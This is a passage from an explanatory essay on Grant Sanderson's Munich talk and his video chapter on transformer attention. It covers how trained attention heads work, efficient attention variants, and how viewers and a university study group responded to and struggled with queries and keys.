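In chapter 6, the argument about hardware comes only in the last paragraphs. The chapter begins with three meanings of "mole", then a tower that becomes the Eiffel Tower and then a miniature one, and a mystery novel that breaks off at "Therefore the murderer was". These examples show better than the talk's opening why words need context, including context from many pages earlier. But a reader who meets queries and keys before the argument about hardware may find them arbitrary. Sanderson and Sun recognize this risk in chapter 5, where they explain that models must follow a certain format to train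 well at scale, with parameters that affect the data only through weighted sums. The talk's order probably suited an audience of programmers better, because it gave them a reason for each step as it came up.

Both versions are simplified. Chapter 5 says that it skips normalization, which rescales the vectors between steps, and the notes on the talk don't mention normalization. Positions come up in the notes only in an answer about images, where Sanderson said each patch needs a horizontal and a vertical position.

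### What trained heads do

Sanderson and Sun say of the adjective head that "our nouns-and-adjectives example is made up." Sanderson was also careful in Munich, where he spoke of the hope of giving a model the "capacity to do something like this". The example shows what the matrices could do, but we need other evidence to find out what they learn.

Some trained heads are easy to read. AI Engineer, a conference organizer, describes a 2024 demonstration that laid out a language model's calculations in a spreadsheet. In one head, "he" gives about 0.48 of its weight to "Mike", the person it refers to. Other heads in the same model are harder to interpret. Vaswani and colleagues show similarly readable heads from their translation model, such as ones that connect "making" with "more difficult" several words later. They picked these examples for display, so we can't tell from them how common such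 heads are. A large weight also doesn't prove that a token mattered to the final answer, because the value it passes on may be small or later layers may not use it.

Researchers have also found heads that work quite differently from the adjective example. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes induction circuits, which consist of two heads in different layers. These circuits operate, for example, when a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again.

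1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector some information about the token before it. The vector for "Potter" now indicates that it follows "Harry".
2. In a later layer, the second "Harry" produces a query that matches tokens preceded by "Harry". It finds "Potter" and copies information from it, which makes "Potter" a likely next token.

This uses the same queries, keys and values as the talk's example, but it implements a pattern of repetition rather than grammar. It also depends on two layers working together, which an example with a single head can't show.

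### Attention since GPT-3

Most changes to attention since GPT-3 are meant to reduce the time and memory needed to process long texts. Some leave the mathematics unchanged. FlashAttention and PagedAttention, for example, only organize computation and memory better, as *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (2026) notes. Others change what the model stores or compares. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys these up to September 2026.

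Some methods shrink the cache of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries, but several heads share keys and values. If GPT-3's 96 heads shared 8 sets of keys and values, its cache would shrink from 9.7 gigabytes to 0.8. Latent attention stores one compressed vector per token, from which the model can derive the keys and values of all heads. Sparse attention keeps the keys and values but compares each query with only some of them.

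Linear attention goes further and drops the growing list. In its simplest form, it skips softmax and uses the scores directly as weights. In the small case, "creature" would receive 3·(0, 2, 0) + 2·(0, 0, 2) = (0, 6, 4). The model can get the same result without storing individual tokens. It multiplies each value by its key to form a small grid and keeps only the running sum of these grids, here with the rows (0, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 2). Multiplying this sum by the query (2, 0) gives (0, 6, 4) again. With vectors of 128 numbers, the sum always has 16,384 entries, however long the text becomes. An ordinary cache holds that many after 64 tokens. But the sum mixes the tokens together, so the model can no longer look up one of them exactly.

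Many developers therefore combine methods. Of the models that Tan and colleagues could classify, none of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. Their definition includes models that alternate between local and full attention, so even GPT-3 would probably count. More recently, some developers have replaced most attention layers with recurrent ones. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has three linear-attention layers for every layer of latent attention. K2-Horizon, released in September, still uses full grouped-query attention throughout.

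The survey covers only models with published designs, which leaves out the leading closed ones. It compares 11 of the strongest open-weight models, and all of them keep at least some layers that match queries against the keys of individual tokens or compressed groups of tokens.

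## How listeners responded and where they got stuck

### The audience in Munich

Few people who attended in person seem to have said publicly what they thought. TNG called the talk "insightful", but it had organized the conference and so had reason to praise it. Two of TNG's four takeaways concern parallel processing and GPUs, so the argument about hardware evidently came across. But the takeaways are so general that someone could have written them without following the calculation. In Eventible's *Big Techday 2024*, two attendees rated the whole event 5 and 4.44 out of 5, but neither review mentions Sanderson.

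The question session is better evidence of how listeners responded, but Deciphr AI's notes include no question about queries and keys. Listeners may have followed that part, or those who got lost may have kept quiet. Those who spoke mostly asked about topics the talk didn't cover, and at least one knew the problems of older neural networks.

A question about the stability of training led Sanderson to residual connections, where each block computes a change F(x) and outputs x + F(x), as in the talk's example of updating the vector for "creature". Sanderson said this feature is "baked in from the beginning" in transformers.

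It helps because of how backpropagation works. To find out how an early layer affects the loss, the algorithm multiplies together the derivatives of all the later blocks. If x is a single number, an ordinary block contributes F′(x), while a block with a residual connection contributes 1 + F′(x). GPT-3 has 192 blocks, counting attention and multilayer perceptrons. Suppose F′(x) is 0.01 in each of them:

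- Without residual connections, the product is 0.01¹⁹² = 10⁻³⁸⁴, so the first layers get no usable signal.
- With residual connections, it is 1.01¹⁹² ≈ 6.8, so the signal arrives at a reasonable size.

This doesn't guarantee stability. If F′(x) were 0.1 everywhere, the second product would be about 89 million, which is one reason transformers also use normalization. Vihaan's CP Notes' *Transformers*, a study plan that starts with chapters 5 and 6, similarly describes the network as learning each new layer as edits to the previous one. The writer says residual connections "felt unintuitive for a while".

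Another question was about images. Sanderson answered that small patches of the image serve as tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, divides into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 38,416 pairs to compare. Using single pixels would make 50,176 tokens and about 2.5 billion pairs, a problem similar to that of using single letters as tokens in text. Each patch's position needs two coordinates because numbering the patches row by row would put vertical neighbors 14 places apart.

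The session also briefly covered analog computing, which represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages. A simple circuit can compute a weighted sum directly, because the current through a resistor is the voltage times the resistor's conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. Transformers mostly compute weighted sums, so such circuits might save a lot of energy. Sanderson was curious about combining them with digital computers but seems to have made no prediction.

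Sanderson said that "understanding and Clarity rather than humor" should motivate each next step in a talk. He thought a longer presentation holds its audience by promising that they will understand something. He opens the Munich talk by promising to explain why transformers run so well on GPUs.

Sanderson also said he was "especially fond of the interpretability researchers", because they want to know what is going on inside a model. He mentioned superposition, which chapter 7 later covered, as an idea worth exploring.

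### Viewers of the recording

Sanderson's page for the talk gives no view count, but what individual viewers wrote is more informative. A data scientist who blogs as dasarpai published study notes that cover nearly every topic of the talk, including masking, caching and residual connections. The notes describe the query as what a token is "looking for" and the key as how it responds. They contain no worked numerical examples, so they show that the talk is easy to outline but not whether the writer could do the calculation.

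Professional programmers have praised Sanderson's animated version. Willison called chapter 6 "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere". auraham's *The Illustrated Transformer* (2025) is a December thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News about a well-known illustrated article by Jay Alammar. A commenter there called profsummergig had watched Sanderson's videos, including the "excellent talk" in Munich, but wrote that "Q & K still escape me". This is only one person, but Sanderson and Sun warn at the start of chapter 6 that many people find attention confusing.

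### A study group in Little Rock

A discussion group at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock left a more detailed record, though it watched chapter 6 rather than the talk. Its members, who include teachers, students and a programmer with 40 years' experience, stopped the video every minute or two to discuss it. They took about 35 minutes to get through 13 minutes of video, according to the transcript in the Machine Learning Study Group's *Agenda & Minutes (146th meeting, Jan. 17, 2025)* (2025). They had earlier tried to read the 2017 paper and got stuck on an equation.

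After the video showed an embedding being multiplied by the query matrix, one member asked, "Why are we getting a query at the end?" The word "query" probably caused some of the confusion, because in a database a query is something the user types in, whereas in attention it is the result of a multiplication. One member gave a good answer, that adjectives in front of a noun change its meaning. Another said, "We need to change the weights," which is wrong because the weights change only during training, while the query changes with every input.

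The Artificial Intelligence Study Group's *Agenda & Minutes (165th meeting, June 6, 2025)* (2025) shows the group making the same mistake when it resumed the video 20 weeks later. A member asked what the value matrix was and was told that the vectors keep moving until training is over. The programmer then asked how GPT-3's 96 heads related to his own experience that a model ran 20 to 30 times faster when it fit entirely on his graphics card. Others told him that the chapter was about training, but the heads work the same way when a chatbot answers. The speedup more likely came from memory, because the computer rereads the model's parameters for every new token, and the card's own memory is much faster than the rest of the machine's.

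Sanderson and Sun use different colors for parameters and data to prevent confusion between the two. The confusion persisted, perhaps because chapter 6 switches between explaining how a head processes one sentence and explaining why training requires a mask.

Temperature caused a different problem. One member knew from chapter 5 that it belongs to softmax, saw softmax again in attention, and concluded that a higher temperature would make the model take less account of context. Another corrected this, explaining that temperature affects only how the model uses the context to pick a word. The user's setting changes only the last softmax, but the guess was reasonable because the softmax in attention divides by a fixed √d where the last one divides by the temperature T. The talk's more informal treatment of temperature may avoid this confusion.

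The group also asked why the model divides the scores by the square root of the dimension. One member suggested, incorrectly, that this keeps dot products between 0 and 1. The explanation in "Attention Is All You Need" would have answered the question. Scores tend to grow in magnitude as the dimension increases, and the division counteracts that growth.

Listeners came closer on the embedding of "mole". One audience member thought it must be an average of the word's three meanings, and another objected that averaging would blur them. Both can be right, because if the meanings are three perpendicular directions, their average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which has the same dot product with each of them. Attention can then add more of the meaning that fits the context.

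At the end of the video, a member said they were "a little lost" and concluded that watching isn't enough, and that people eventually have to do examples by hand or write the code.

### Four suggested remedies

The replies to profsummergig in auraham's thread offer several ways to get unstuck. The commenter roadside_picnic called attention a reinvention of kernel smoothing, a statistical method, and recommended a write-up by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Kernel smoothing estimates an unknown value as a weighted average of known ones, with more weight on the cases that are closer:

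estimate at x = (K(x, x₁)·y₁ + K(x, x₂)·y₂ + …) / (K(x, x₁) + K(x, x₂) + …)

The function K, called the kernel, measures closeness. Suppose someone wants to estimate the price of a 90-square-meter house from three sales, using K = e^(−difference²/800).

| Floor area | Price | K | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m² | €400,000 | 0.88 | 49.7% |
| 100 m² | €500,000 | 0.88 | 49.7% |
| 150 m² | €800,000 | 0.01 | 0.6% |

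The estimate is about €452,000. The query is 90, the keys are the three known floor areas, and the values are the prices. Attention uses the same formula, with K = e^(q·k/√d). If all keys have the same length, it is identical to smoothing with a bell-shaped kernel like the one above, because the factors that differ cancel out.

The comparison explains why a token needs both a key and a value. A sale's floor area determines how much it counts, and its price is what it contributes. The Munich talk also presents attention as a weighted sum, but its "fluffy" example makes the difference between key and value harder to see, because the same adjective provides both the match and the meaning. Calling attention a "reinvention" of kernel smoothing goes a bit too far, because a person ordinarily chooses what counts as close in kernel smoothing, whereas a transformer learns it. The comparison also helps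 mainly people who already know some statistics.

Another commenter, red2awn, advised profsummergig to implement a transformer, saying that watching videos would never be enough. This matches the conclusion in Little Rock. But roadside_picnic had implemented attention many times before kernel smoothing helped them understand it, so programming doesn't guarantee understanding either. It does let people change a number and see what happens. In the "fluffy blue creature" example, multiplying the query matrix by 10 raises the weight on "fluffy" from 62% to 99.9%. The talk describes all the operations needed to try this with a single head, but a viewer building a complete model would have to look up normalization and text positions.

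D-Machine suggested not taking the names seriously, because the terms are "largely arbitrary" and the matrices simply transform vectors. The mathematics mostly supports this. The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, W_QᵀW_K. In the small example, this product has the rows (0, 3, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Rows stand for the token to update and columns for the token it draws on, both in the order animal, fluffy, blue. Animals therefore draw on fluffy tokens with a score of 3 and on blue ones with a score of 2, and all other scores are 0. Doubling all queries and halving all keys would leave the scores unchanged, so a query has no meaning apart from the keys.

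A learner who can't make sense of the query and key vectors may find this grid easier. Models keep the query and key matrices separate, and split the value matrix, because a combined matrix would be far larger in each case. The names "query" and "key" are still useful, though, because they show that the score depends on which word is the query. "Creature" scores 3 with "fluffy", but "fluffy" scores 0 with "creature". D-Machine's preferred term, "similarity matrix", would suggest that the two scores are equal.

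In *Intro to Machine Learning Lecture 9* at MIT, Shen (2026) takes the opposite approach and shows where the names "query", "key" and "value" come from. Shen recaps word embeddings with video edited from 3Blue1Brown, then shows a Python dictionary in which the key "apple" has the value "pomme" and "lemon" has "citron". The query "orange" matches no key, so an ordinary look-up fails, but a "soft" look-up returns a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. For programmers, this is probably a better starting point than the image Sanderson used in Munich of a word that asks questions.

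Finally, throw310822 reported that the usual resources hadn't worked but a conversation with the chatbot Claude had. Unlike a recording, Claude could answer questions about each point. Chatbots can be wrong, as were some of the human answers in Little Rock, but a learner can check either with a small calculation. It's unclear from the thread whether any of these remedies worked for profsummergig, who replied only to ask whether attention really needs shorter vectors for queries and keys. D-Machine answered that they are mostly a way to save computation.

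### Objections to the explanation

Some commenters objected to the explanations themselves. In a reply to libraryofbabel in the same thread, ozgung argued that tutorials mislead people by illustrating attention with words, since words matter only at the input and the transformer's blocks process something else. This is partly right, because after a few layers the vector at the position of "creature" can contain information from the whole passage, which the label "the vector for creature" hides. But words also matter at the output, where the model gives every token a score. Sanderson also made clear that the method isn't specific to language when he said "you can tokenize essentially anything," although most viewers probably remember "fluffy blue creature."

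Ludditus' post *How does a LLM work?* discusses the chapters and the museum film. It says they help to some extent, but calls all such videos superficial because they are popular science and their makers don't work in the field. That criticism is hard to defend for the chapters, which contain enough detail to count GPT-3's attention parameters exactly.

Ludditus also complains that predicting the next word describes only the model, and that the whole chatbot needs separate language processing to read the question and write the answer. In fact, the same transformer does both, and the surrounding software mainly converts text to tokens and back. Ludditus is more convincing when asking how chatbots produce long chains of reasoning and handle several languages. The talk's account of training predates the large increase in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't answer the question about reasoning.

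The most serious objection came from libraryofbabel, who found Alammar's illustrations helpful but rarely needed the knowledge when building software with language models. libraryofbabel warned that expecting to explain a model's behavior from its architecture "is a trap". As late as 2023, many people had argued from the architecture that language models would never do well on new programming or mathematics problems, and they were wrong. Another commenter said that carpenters don't need to understand wood at the molecular level, and a member of the Little Rock group made the same point about drivers and thermodynamics.

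The commenter energy123 argued that comments in AI-written code improve the code, because later tokens can draw on them like notes on a scratchpad. Another commenter called this a guess. The architecture allows it, but only an experiment could show whether a model uses its comments this way.

Sanderson had said much the same in Munich. He called understanding what a trained model does "an entirely separate question from the design of the network itself", so the objection applies to viewers who expect too much from the talk, not to its claims. Knowing the design helps with questions about resource use and limits, such as why long texts need so much memory, and libraryofbabel said it clarified context size, among other things. An AI engineer in the thread, holtkam2, also rarely uses the theory at work but finds that it gives a better sense of a model's constraints.

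### Crowds for a different lecture

The best-documented student audiences were for "Who cares about high-dimensional spheres?", a lecture Sanderson had given at Stanford in November 2025. More than 400 people came to hear it at the University of Wisconsin–Madison on 13 February 2026, and some sat on the floor, according to The Daily Cardinal's *‘Mathematicians are just going crazy’* (2026). Four days later he spoke at UC Santa Cruz, which had arranged the visit in under 48 hours. UC Santa Cruz's *Against all odds, popular math animator Grant Sanderson wooed into the redwoods* describes a full room, dozens of people outside and a standing ovation.

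In Madison, Sanderson began by asking how likely it is that two numbers picked at random between −1 and 1 have squares that add up to less than 1. (The Daily Cardinal leaves out the squares, which would make the answer 87.5%.) The pair is a random point in a square, and the condition holds inside a circle, so the probability is π/4, or 78.5%. With three numbers, the square becomes a cube and the circle a ball, and the probability is π/6, or 52.4%. When the number of dimensions n is even, a ball of radius 1 has volume π^(n/2)/(n/2)!. The factorial eventually grows faster than the power of π, so in 100 dimensions the volume is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

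Sanderson used language models to give the students a reason to care about high-dimensional geometry. He told them that a model turns text into a huge list of numbers, and that researchers gain insight by treating the list as a point in space. The abstract in Stanford Mathematics Research Center's *MRC Public Lecture* also connects the geometry to the improvements that scale alone can bring. One of its questions, how much of a sphere's area lies near the equator, is directly relevant to the Munich talk. In high dimensions nearly all of it does, so two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. But the lecture is about geometry, so its success is little evidence of how well Sanderson explains attention.

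Attendance and applause show that students like Sanderson and expect to enjoy the lecture, and many of them had grown up with his videos, but neither measures learning. To measure what people learn from the Munich talk, researchers would have to test them before and after it, and ideally compare them with a group that spent the same amount of time reading a written explanation. A good test could ask them to compute a few attention weights by hand and to say which numbers in the model change when a user types a new sentence.
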